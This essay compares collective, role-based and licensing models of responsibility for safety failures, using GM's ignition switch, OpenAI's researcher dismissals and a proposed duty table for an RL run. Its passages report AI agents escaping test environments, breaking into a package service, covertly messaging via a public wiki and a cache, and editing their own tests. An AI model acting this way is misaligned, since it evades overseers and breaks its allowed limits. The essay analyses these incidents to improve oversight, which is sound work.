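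People outside GM, including a state trooper, connected the switch with the airbags as early as 2007. The trooper's accident report sat in GM's legal department for about six years, and according to Representative Morgan Griffith, only a legal assistant opened the file. By 2011 GM's staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and its outside lawyers had warned that a court could award punitive damages for the delay. DeGiorgio then told the company's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart, compared them and found the change, but GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

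Part of the delay was deliberate, so shared responsibility explains the earlier years much better than the last two. In 2015 the Department of Justice charged GM with a scheme to conceal facts from NHTSA. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*.

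### The nod and the salute

Valukas's witnesses had names for two of the company's habits. In the "GM nod", described by Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan but leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point outwards at others to show that the responsibility is somebody else's. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes the finding that a "proliferation of committees" made this possible. Valukas also struggled to establish who had made any decision.

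A nod is easy to overlook because the minutes of the meeting look fine. The committee has heard the problem and agreed on a solution, so everybody can honestly report that the matter is being handled. But the minutes don't list anyone who has to act by a given date.

Adding people can therefore make a check worse. Suppose five reviewers make mistakes independently, and each would catch a certain fault 80 per cent of the time when working alone. If they are just as careful in a group, all five will miss the fault about once in 3,000 cases. But if each of them skims, trusting the other four, and catches it only 10 per cent of the time, all five will miss it in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a single careful reviewer.

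Steven Oakley, a GM employee, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. DeGiorgio, whom GM dismissed in 2014, said in an interview, "I did my job the best I could." An unnamed executive said the custom at GM was to stay in your box and let nobody else into it.

### Thirteen deaths or 124

GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths, counting only cases where an airbag had failed. It therefore included one victim of a crash but left out Natasha Weigel, who had been sitting in the back of the same car. The compensation fund GM set up received 4,343 claims, accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

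Neither figure is an exact count of the people the switch killed. Autoblog (2015) reported that the fund's lawyers made no technical evaluations and ignored any negligence by the driver, to pay families quickly. In 61 per cent of the accepted claims, another factor, such as drink or an unfastened seat belt, may have been involved. The fund also rejected more than nine claims in ten, and some of those may have been genuine but impossible to document.

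### When a group can owe what no member could do

Only GM as a company had the money, dealers and parts to recall the 2.6 million cars affected; no engineer there could have done it. This is the best reason to think that groups have duties of their own. If only a group can prevent some harm, a list of each member's separate duties will leave out the most important duty. The same is true of an AI company that has to shut down every copy of a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

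The philosopher Stephanie Collins develops this position in *Group Duties* (2019). She argues that a group can hold a duty only if it has a procedure for making decisions as a group. The procedure must draw on what the members know and want, produce a decision that may differ from what any one of them would have chosen, and assign them tasks for carrying it out. Companies and functioning committees have such a procedure, but the passengers on a bus do not.

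Under this theory, when a group like this has a duty, each member acquires a duty to use their own position to get the group to fulfill it. On one of GM's committees, an engineer might have had to insist on a dated decision about the switch, and a manager to find the money for it. The company's responsibility doesn't excuse its members from acting, because it is the reason they have duties of their own.

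*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, describes the problem as one in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. GM fits this description only in part. DeGiorgio approved a part that he knew was below specification, so at least one individual clearly did wrong. But an engineer who attended one meeting in 2005, heard that some keys were a nuisance and agreed to a cheap remedy may have done nothing blameworthy. If most of the committee members were like that engineer, blaming them individually would not explain GM's serious failure.

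### A duty to organise

The staff of the frontier AI companies, as a group, are more like the passengers on the bus, because they work for competitors and have no common procedure for making decisions. This may seem to imply that they cannot have a collective duty to slow down a dangerous project, even if together they could easily do it.

Suppose a tree has fallen on a cyclist, and lifting it would take all four of the strangers standing nearby. They are not a group that can make decisions, but it would be absurd to say that they may all walk away. Collins argues that each stranger has a duty to take steps towards acting together, such as calling to the others and responding when they call. Sometimes the first step is to form a group that can make decisions, and that group can then take on the larger duty. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart similarly allow that a loose collection of people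 can be responsible when they could reasonably be expected to organise themselves.

Iris Marion Young reached a related conclusion about sweatshops in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Someone who buys a cheap shirt takes part in a system that produces abuse, though they have not wronged the worker who sewed the shirt in the way an abusive factory owner has. Young argues that everyone who takes part in such a system shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can fulfil only by joining with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privileges, their own interest in the change and how easily they can act with others. By these measures, a chief scientist whom a company could hardly replace would be expected to do much more than a contractor hired for six months.

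Young wanted to keep this responsibility separate from blame, because people who feel accused tend to become defensive. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who have a responsibility and keep ignoring it eventually deserve blame. Nussbaum seems right, at least about AI companies, because people trying to meet a release date will probably neglect a duty if nobody can ever be blamed for neglecting it.

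### Too many people to ask

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI brings an abundance of responsible people, not the shortage that much of the debate about AI assumes. The argument rests on a mild form of responsibility that Kiener calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

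Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, despite taking every precaution. The driver deserves no blame, but the parents can still demand that the driver explain what happened and acknowledge a part in it. A driver who dismissed the death as nothing to do with them would be treating the family with contempt. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which for the driver includes giving an answer.

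In another version of the case, an AI system drives the lorry instead of a person. Software engineers wrote the programs that control the lorry, a quality team tested the system in unusual situations, compliance officers checked it against the regulations, and designers decided which alerts the user would see. All of them had some obligation to guard against accidents, and all may have contributed to this one. On this account, many people owe the family an answer, and the challenge is deciding what to do when there are so many.

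Kiener admits that this is "not a knockdown argument" for strict answerability, and many philosophers hold that people answer only for what reflects their judgement. The argument also fits some of GM's failures awkwardly. DeGiorgio helped cause the crashes by approving the switch, but it is less natural to say that an investigator caused them by leaving a file unopened. Since a person is answerable only if they already had an obligation, the argument also cannot establish who should have had one. A company could adopt Kiener's view and require forty people to explain themselves after an incident without having made anyone responsible for reading the graders beforehand.

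### What technology workers say about ownership

In 2020 and 2021, researchers interviewed 63 employees of a large multinational technology company and asked them, among other things, who is responsible for AI. Most were engineers and data scientists, but some worked in departments such as marketing, law and human resources. The findings on responsibility come from 27 of the interviews.

The employees disagreed about who was responsible, and some did not know. Others thought that everyone shared responsibility, that different teams each had a part, or that it belonged to one role. A few wanted it to be both shared and precisely assigned, which is close to what Collins recommends. One employee suggested a chain of custody that would let any data scientist see who had been responsible for the previous step.

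The researchers identified three obstacles to taking responsibility. First, everything around a product kept changing. Second, people focused on their own piece of a system and lost sight of the harm the whole might do. Third, the company's structure kept engineers from owning a product and its effects. Employees said nobody discussed responsibility until something went wrong, when people panicked and pointed fingers, much as GM employees did in the GM salute. Some proposed an ethics committee, but others worried that engineers would then see ethics as the committee's job.

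This was one company, and the researchers found many participants through earlier ones, so people who already cared about ethics may be overrepresented. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. They are better evidence of how engineers experience divided work than of how common each view is at today's frontier companies.

### Letters from AI company staff

Staff at AI companies have begun to act together, mostly by writing letters. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously to the board and regulators, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is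 not enough* reported their complaint that companies had already retaliated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which suggests they thought signing was risky.

In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on the military use of AI. They believed the US government was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is very close to Collins's first step for strangers, since people can hardly act together before they know who else is willing.

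The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

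OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials. It is harder to show that the letter changed what any company did. Three weeks later, OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its training, but it had just lost control of its own agents and would have had good reason to pause without the letter.

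Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. That probably made the letter safer to sign, and a letter with 1,300 names is harder to ignore than one with thirteen. But it also makes the letter weak evidence that the workforce can oppose its employers. The signatories have no shared procedure for deciding what to do if the government does nothing, so they have taken only the first step towards being a group in Collins's sense.

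They turned to the government, arguing that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. That is a fair argument about the overall pace of development, where the companies are like the strangers around the tree. It does not excuse a company from work it can do by itself, such as checking whether a model can edit its own tests. That check might take a day, and no competitor has to agree to it.

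### Whether GM counts against collective duty

GM was an organised company with a board, a budget and the power to recall its cars, which it eventually used. It had a duty to act, and NHTSA fined it $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. The case shows how a group can have a duty and still fail to meet it on time when it never divides that duty into tasks with named owners and deadlines.

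GM already had many roles, including a design engineer for the switch, a chief engineer for the car and investigators for airbags, so the problem was not simply a shortage of roles. The danger came from the way the switch and the airbags worked together, which no role covered. A group of people from different specialities was a sensible way to look for it, and GM had created one. The group missed the danger because somebody had already labelled the problem an inconvenience, and apparently no member was responsible for questioning that label.

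An AI company could easily repeat this. A meeting of reward designers, evaluators and security staff might hear that a model sometimes edits its tests, agree that this is a quirk of coding tasks, and move on. Before the meeting ends, one of them should take on finding out what else the same habit could lead the model to do, with a date for reporting back and someone to tell if the others lose interest.

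GM took steps in this direction. Barra created the post of vice president of global vehicle safety for Jeff Boyer, added 35 safety investigators and started a programme to encourage staff to report dangers. GM also dismissed 15 people. DeGette told the House committee that a source close to the company had said the dismissals mainly made the remaining employees more afraid of losing their jobs.

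## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

In October 2026, three former OpenAI researchers said that their dismissal had left the remaining staff more afraid for their jobs, much as GM's dismissals reportedly had. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's programme on safety cases, the structured documentation of a training run's safety. All three jobs involved looking for misalignment or preparing for it, so the case bears on what people need to carry out that duty, although much of the case is still in dispute.

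### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no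 examples.

The three researchers describe quite different events. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. It says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

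Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In another version, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly inspected the three researchers' personal phones. They had been exchanging Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, and had set the messages to delete automatically. The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company or leaking a story about the design of its Astra model to The Information, a technology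 news site.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI does not appear to dispute that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, but the two sides disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". They could both be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential details but no settled rule for an employee whose job is to help outsiders investigate it. Balesni's defence is also open to question, because removing sensitive details satisfies a policy only if the company agrees about which details are sensitive.

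OpenAI has not published the policies, the findings of its investigation or the name of whoever made the decision. If the chats were set to disappear, some of the evidence may be gone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the dismissals were retaliation, an overreaction or a reasonable response to a serious breach. The answer may differ for each of the three people, since opening an email by mistake is much less serious than sending a model's design to a friend.

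Most of the evidence that colleagues are now afraid comes from the three researchers, who have a stake in the matter, but their account is easy to believe. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid, so their safest course is to speak to outside evaluators as little as possible. This would be true even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals. The company could reduce the damage by publishing the rule it applied, without having to publish its evidence.

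Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers.

The lawmakers' letter also alleges, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, not everyone was too afraid to speak up, and at least one warning reached people who could have slowed the work. In that case, the two employees needed someone who was obliged to address the monitoring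 problem itself.

### The German wiki

While OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, it was keeping another incident from the public. Its agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that the researchers connected with OpenAI. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

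OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. As Nolan reports the exchange, this denial does not address the employees' main claim, which was about executives. Outsiders cannot test that claim while the employees remain anonymous, though people who feared for their jobs would be unlikely to give their names.

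OpenAI argued in its defence that the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment. This argument has some merit, because models often misbehave in small ways during training, and a company that announced every case would bury the important ones. But after the Hugging Face break-in, Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, so the company could hardly doubt that outsiders wanted to know. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer.

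The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. According to Nolan, the EU's reporting deadline is 15 days for a serious incident and two days for the most severe. If OpenAI sent the report in June, it told a regulator promptly while staying silent in public. If it sent the report only after Reuters published its story, the report would look much more like a response to exposure. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

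Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman two days later, asking when OpenAI had learned that the agents were using outside sites and why it had not disclosed this. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether the committee lacked the information to object or had it and accepted the decision not to disclose.

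### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. The EU code of practice also includes a non-retaliation measure. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It went to a Senate committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

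| | SB 53 | EU code, Measure 8.3 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed | Not law |
| Whom it covers | "Covered employees": those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers at companies that sign | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| Subject of the warning | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Systemic risks from the company's models | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
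| Whom the worker may tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The competent authorities | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in authority at the company |

SB 53 would probably cover an alignment researcher who found that an unreleased model had learned to switch off the software that monitors it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model or using it internally. A reward designer who came across the same behaviour might not be a covered employee, since assessing such risks may not be part of the job. The designer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but not people who report only a danger.

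Even a covered employee must meet a high threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind. That is hard to show when the evidence is a coding assistant that edits its tests, or a vague sense that a model has changed for the worse. The protection is therefore weakest early on, when a warning would be easiest to act on.

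SB 53 offers an easier route by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before staff use a model internally, and then skips the test, a covered employee can report that without proving that the model is dangerous. The value of this protection depends on how much the company promised.

A warning about the unreleased model could also qualify under the EU code, which covers development. But the code lists non-retaliation only as an example of good practice, and gives a dismissed researcher no claim for compensation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive provides enforceable rights and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but someone employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

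The federal bill would give the broadest protection. It would cover dangers that arise in development, whatever the worker's job description, and a dismissed worker could win reinstatement. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

None of the three lists an outside evaluator among the people a worker may tell. If Korbak had warned his manager about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would probably have protected him. He had only his employer's permission for his conversations with METR, and the two sides now disagree about how far that permission went. In a lawsuit under SB 53, the burden of proof would shift to the company only if the employee showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

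### What a company may fairly keep secret

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its researchers tell outsiders. A competitor could copy a model's design, and a detailed account of how agents escaped a test environment could help someone repeat the attack. Companies also have to protect customers' data and employees' personal details. Spying is a real danger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

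Disappearing messages are also a fair concern because they make it impossible to check afterwards what someone disclosed. This also hurts honest researchers, who lose their best proof that they followed the rules. But many people use disappearing messages for privacy, so using them is not evidence of a leak.

Secrecy about safety problems is harder to justify than secrecy about a model's design. Outsiders could have learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a public wiki without learning anything about how the model was built. In American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but this does not cover disclosure to an evaluator such as METR.

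### Channels that both sides can use

A written agreement could settle most of these questions before an investigation begins. It would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and sort information by how freely they may share it. Incident dates and summaries of a model's behaviour might need no approval. A named reviewer might need to check training logs, and would have to answer within a day so that delays could not block the investigation. The evaluator could read the most sensitive design documents on the company's own machines but take no copies.

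The conversations should take place in a channel that keeps records, so that both sides can consult the same messages if a company later accuses its contact of saying too much. Korbak and colleagues ask for part of this in their letter, urging OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and the dismissed researchers feared that the company would use their departure as a pretext to back away from that promise. It has not abandoned the promise entirely, and in November it announced a pilot of on-site assessments with four organisations, including METR. How safe employees feel talking to the assessors will depend partly on whether the pilot's rules protect employees as well as evaluators.

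David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out to Nolan that, even with an agreed channel, evaluators have access only as long as the company allows it, and they want to stay on good terms with it. They may therefore hesitate to press an employee's complaint. Employees also need a way to reach the board or the authorities without going through the managers they are worried about. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers must also update the employee on the investigation every month, which is valuable because it obliges someone to respond.

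A company could also have the board's safety committee review any proposed dismissal of someone who works with outside evaluators. The committee could read the confidential evidence, speak to the employee, and tell the remaining staff which rule the person had broken. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee after they had lost their jobs.

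## The three models compared across the cases

Fear of dismissal can stop people from giving a warning, but in several of the earlier cases people had little to fear, and the warning still didn't reach those who needed it, or nobody thought to give one. The table compares seven failures by who knew of the danger, whose job it was to act, who could stop the work, and what people risked by speaking up. The last column shows whether people failed to notice the danger, report it, or stop the work.

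| Failure | Who had the information | Whose job it was to act | Who could stop the work | Cost of speaking up | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | An internal team in May, on-call staff in June, incident responders in July | Unclear in May; then on-call staff and incident leaders | Incident leaders in July; OpenAI does not say for May and June | No sign that fear silenced anyone at the time | Passing on, stopping |
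| GPT-4o update | Testers, as a vague unease | Nobody had to answer the testers | Whoever approved the release | None reported | Noticing, stopping |
| Google's run in the Gemini 4 Argon report | Apparently nobody during the run | Google does not say | Google does not say; normally the training-run lead | None reported | Noticing |
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Those managers, and senior officials who never heard | Demotion for McDonald after he testified | Passing on, stopping |
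| Columbia | Engineers studying the foam strike | The Mission Management Team | Nothing to stop; Linda Ham could have obtained pictures | Going over a manager's head | Passing on, acting |
| Hyatt Regency | Nobody had done the calculation | Gillum and Duncan | Either, by rejecting the drawings | A delay | Noticing |
| GM ignition switch | Different staff each knew a part | Several committees | Senior managers, by a recall | One employee feared for his job | All three, over a decade |

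The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Outside investigators questioned witnesses at NASA and GM, whereas most of what is known about the three AI failures comes from the companies. "None reported" may only mean that nobody has complained in public. If two employees did warn OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring beforehand, the break-in was partly a failure to act on their warning.

### Which model helps at which step

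At the Hyatt and in Google's run, one competent person checking one thing would have found the fault. A role can specify that check and when it must be done. A licence adds training and a personal reason to be careful, though Gillum had both. The dangers in the GPT-4o update and GM's switch were harder to find because each came from a combination of factors, which a group from several specialities is more likely to spot.

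Sometimes nobody has a test for the problem. Cheng points out that when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it was very good at controlling its chain of thought, because the benchmark for measuring this did not yet exist. In such cases, the most a company can do under any of the three models is make someone responsible for looking for these problems.

A collective duty works fairly well for getting warnings sent, because the first person to see a problem may have no safety role, and everyone can be obliged to report. The role-based model is better at getting warnings answered because it names a person who must reply, whereas a collective duty works badly for this, as GM's committees showed. A licence can oblige an engineer to notify an outside authority, but that helps little if no authority is ready to respond.

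A role can stop the work most quickly if the company gives it real authority to do so, but the company can also take that authority away. A licence helps most when an employer presses someone to ignore a known danger, as Thiokol's managers did before Challenger's launch. Nothing published about the three AI failures shows an engineer in quite that position. A refusal by a whole workforce would be hard to punish, but people can't organise one in the half hour after an alert.

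### What each model would have changed in the three AI failures

The facts below come from the companies' accounts. The conclusions about what would have happened if duties had been assigned differently are judgements that can't be tested.

**Google's misplaced penalty.** A role-based duty would have required the engineer who connected the grader, and a second person, to confirm before the run that the grader could not read the model's reasoning. This would very probably have prevented the error, because they could have looked up the setting. A general instruction to review environments might have failed, as it did at Anthropic.

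A licensing examination could also have covered the danger, since OpenAI had published its warning and the blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* had turned it into a slogan. But the run was small and never fed into a product, so Sharma's exemption for research would probably have left the engineer unlicensed. A collective duty would have helped only if the team had turned it into a specific check, such as an automatic test that every run had to pass.

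**The GPT-4o update.** Before the rollout began on 24 April 2025, a role-based model would have required the training-run lead to test the combined model for every fault that the Model Spec discourages, and the person approving the release to answer the testers in writing. The test would probably have caught the flattery. Without it, the approver might have answered only that trial users liked the model.

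A licence would probably have changed nothing, unless testing for sycophancy before a release was already accepted practice at other companies.

The case for a collective duty is stronger here than in the other two failures. The testers, the reward designers and the researchers studying emotional reliance each knew something relevant. If they had been required to confer before launch, they might well have identified the problem, but someone would still have had to decide whether to delay.

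**The Hugging Face break-in.** The earliest opportunity came on 8 May 2026, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break through the service that supplied its software packages. A role-based duty could have required the environment's designer to show beforehand that the task was solvable with the tools provided. This would have removed some of the incentive to break through, but perhaps not enough, because OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make it difficult to guarantee a proper solution to every problem.

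The 26 May sighting was a better opportunity. The team that saw the message board would have had to tell the training-run lead, who would have had to pause the run or record a reason for continuing. The research agents that built a new message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Closing both in May would therefore probably have prevented this break-in. It might not have prevented a later one, since the agents found another weakness in the same service after OpenAI repaired the first.

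A licence would probably have made little difference, because the research exemption could have applied here too and the on-call staff may have needed information more than training. A joint duty on security staff and researchers would have suited the June alert better, but would still have depended on a particular person answering the phone.

### A method for mapping responsibility

Companies can look for such gaps before an accident. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) set out a way to do this for safety-critical systems that contain AI. Each entry in their model has the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The entry must also specify whether the responsibility is role-based, causal, legal or moral.

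The analysts first list the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operating and developing the system. They then list the tasks, the legal duties, and resources such as datasets and warnings, and work back to the development tasks behind them. They connect all of these in a diagram that shows who uses what, who is subordinate to whom, and where one actor stands in for another.

The analysts then test each task against a set of guidewords, an approach adapted from industrial hazard studies. The task might be missing, late, incorrect, only partly done, duplicated, given to the wrong actor, or given to someone with too much to do already. For each possibility, they ask what harm could follow and assign any new safety task to someone.

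Ryan and colleagues apply the method to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept reclassifying what was ahead, and each time it lost the information about the pedestrian's path. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable.

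The diagram of the crash includes the driver's failure, but it also includes Uber's failure to monitor the driver's attention and traces the late warning to Uber's insufficient risk analysis. Each of these earlier failures left more for the driver to catch. Ryan and colleagues had to treat Uber as a single actor because the public material did not name the people responsible for its development tasks. The accounts from AI companies have the same limitation.

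Their other example is a tool they are developing to predict complications of diabetes. Many of the safeguards they found against its mistakes would give the doctor extra work, such as discussing the prediction with the patient or following up over time. A series of sensible fixes could therefore overload the doctor.

The method has had little testing. The crash analysis used a known outcome, and support for the diabetes analysis comes mainly from expert review. There is no evidence yet that companies using the method have fewer accidents. For now, it is useful because it makes people write down who does what and then consider awkward questions about the list.

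### Duties for one training run

Suppose a company is about to begin a six-week reinforcement learning run for a new frontier model. The model will use software tools to attempt coding tasks in thousands of environments. The table illustrates one possible allocation of duties, based on the earlier failures. No company has tested it.

| Duty-holder | Must look for | Must escalate when | May stop | Checked by |
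|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designer | Rewards for cheating, graders that can read the reasoning, impossible tasks | A fault remains after a repair, or someone waives a check | Their own environments | A second designer, before the run |
| Training-run lead | Effects of combined rewards, sudden jumps in scores, missing checks | Behaviour crosses a limit set before the run | The whole run | Staff of the independent safety executive |
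| Evaluator | Behaviour the company's rules discourage, and attempts to leave the test environment | The model fails a test, or time runs out before the test is complete | Any test, and approval of the tested version | An alignment researcher who repeats some tests |
| Alignment researcher | Unfamiliar misalignment, in high-scoring and random attempts | A worrying pattern remains unexplained after a day | Any environment, for 48 hours | Another researcher, and outside evaluators |
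| On-call responder | Signs of a crossed boundary, and earlier alerts about the same system | They cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes | Any run or test | A weekly review of dismissed alerts |
| Research executive | Too little time, staff or computing power for the checks | Anyone requests an exception, or a serious incident occurs | All training | The independent safety executive |
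| Independent safety executive | Patterns across runs, and unanswered warnings | The research executive disputes a stop | Any run, and any restart after a serious alert | Internal auditors and the board committee |
| Board committee | Whether warnings change decisions | Executives ignore its ruling, or the law requires a report | Any release or restart | Outside assessors and regulators |

Suppose that on the ninth day an alignment researcher finds two agents leaving notes for each other in a software cache. The limits set before the run prohibit unauthorised communication, so the researcher closes the environment and pages the on-call responder. After 30 minutes the responder cannot rule out a breach, so the run stops.

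The training-run lead may find this absurd, since the notes are only about a missing file. To restart, the lead must persuade the independent safety executive, whose staff first check for earlier alerts involving the cache. Here, many people can stop some part of the work, but nobody responsible for the schedule can restart it alone.

The limits need different levels so that not every oddity is treated as an emergency. OpenAI's August plan distinguishes behaviour that needs immediate containment, behaviour to correct during training and behaviour to correct before the next run. The lead could sort known behaviours into these groups beforehand, with the safety executive's approval. Unfamiliar behaviour should go in the most serious group until someone has explained it. GM's engineers instead started with a mild label for stalling, calling it an inconvenience.

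The safety executive should also decide how far an investigation goes. Willison quotes a Reuters report that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity after the Hugging Face break-in. An executive trying to contain the damage from one incident has a reason to keep the inquiry narrow. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. The board committee could commission one.

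The guidewords show problems in this allocation too. "Missing" applies to the shared code that connects graders to the model, because none of the eight people owns it. Anthropic's exposure of its models' reasoning came from code of this kind, so the lead should name an owner before the run starts. "Overloaded" probably applies to the lead, who has to watch the rewards, scores and paperwork while keeping to a schedule. A deputy without a deadline could take over the record of checks.

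### When duties overlap

The reward designer, the evaluator and the alignment researcher all look for cheating, so each could relax and rely on the others. Their work should still overlap, because people miss things, but it is safer if they use different evidence. The designer examines the grader before the training run, the researcher reads the model's attempts during it, and the evaluator tests the resulting model. None of them should see another's approval before finishing their own check.

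The safety executive's staff could measure how well this review works by hiding known loopholes in some of the environments that designers submit. If the second designer finds only half of them, the company learns that the check is weak before a missed loophole causes harm. The staff would have to remove the hidden loopholes before training, or the model would learn to use them.

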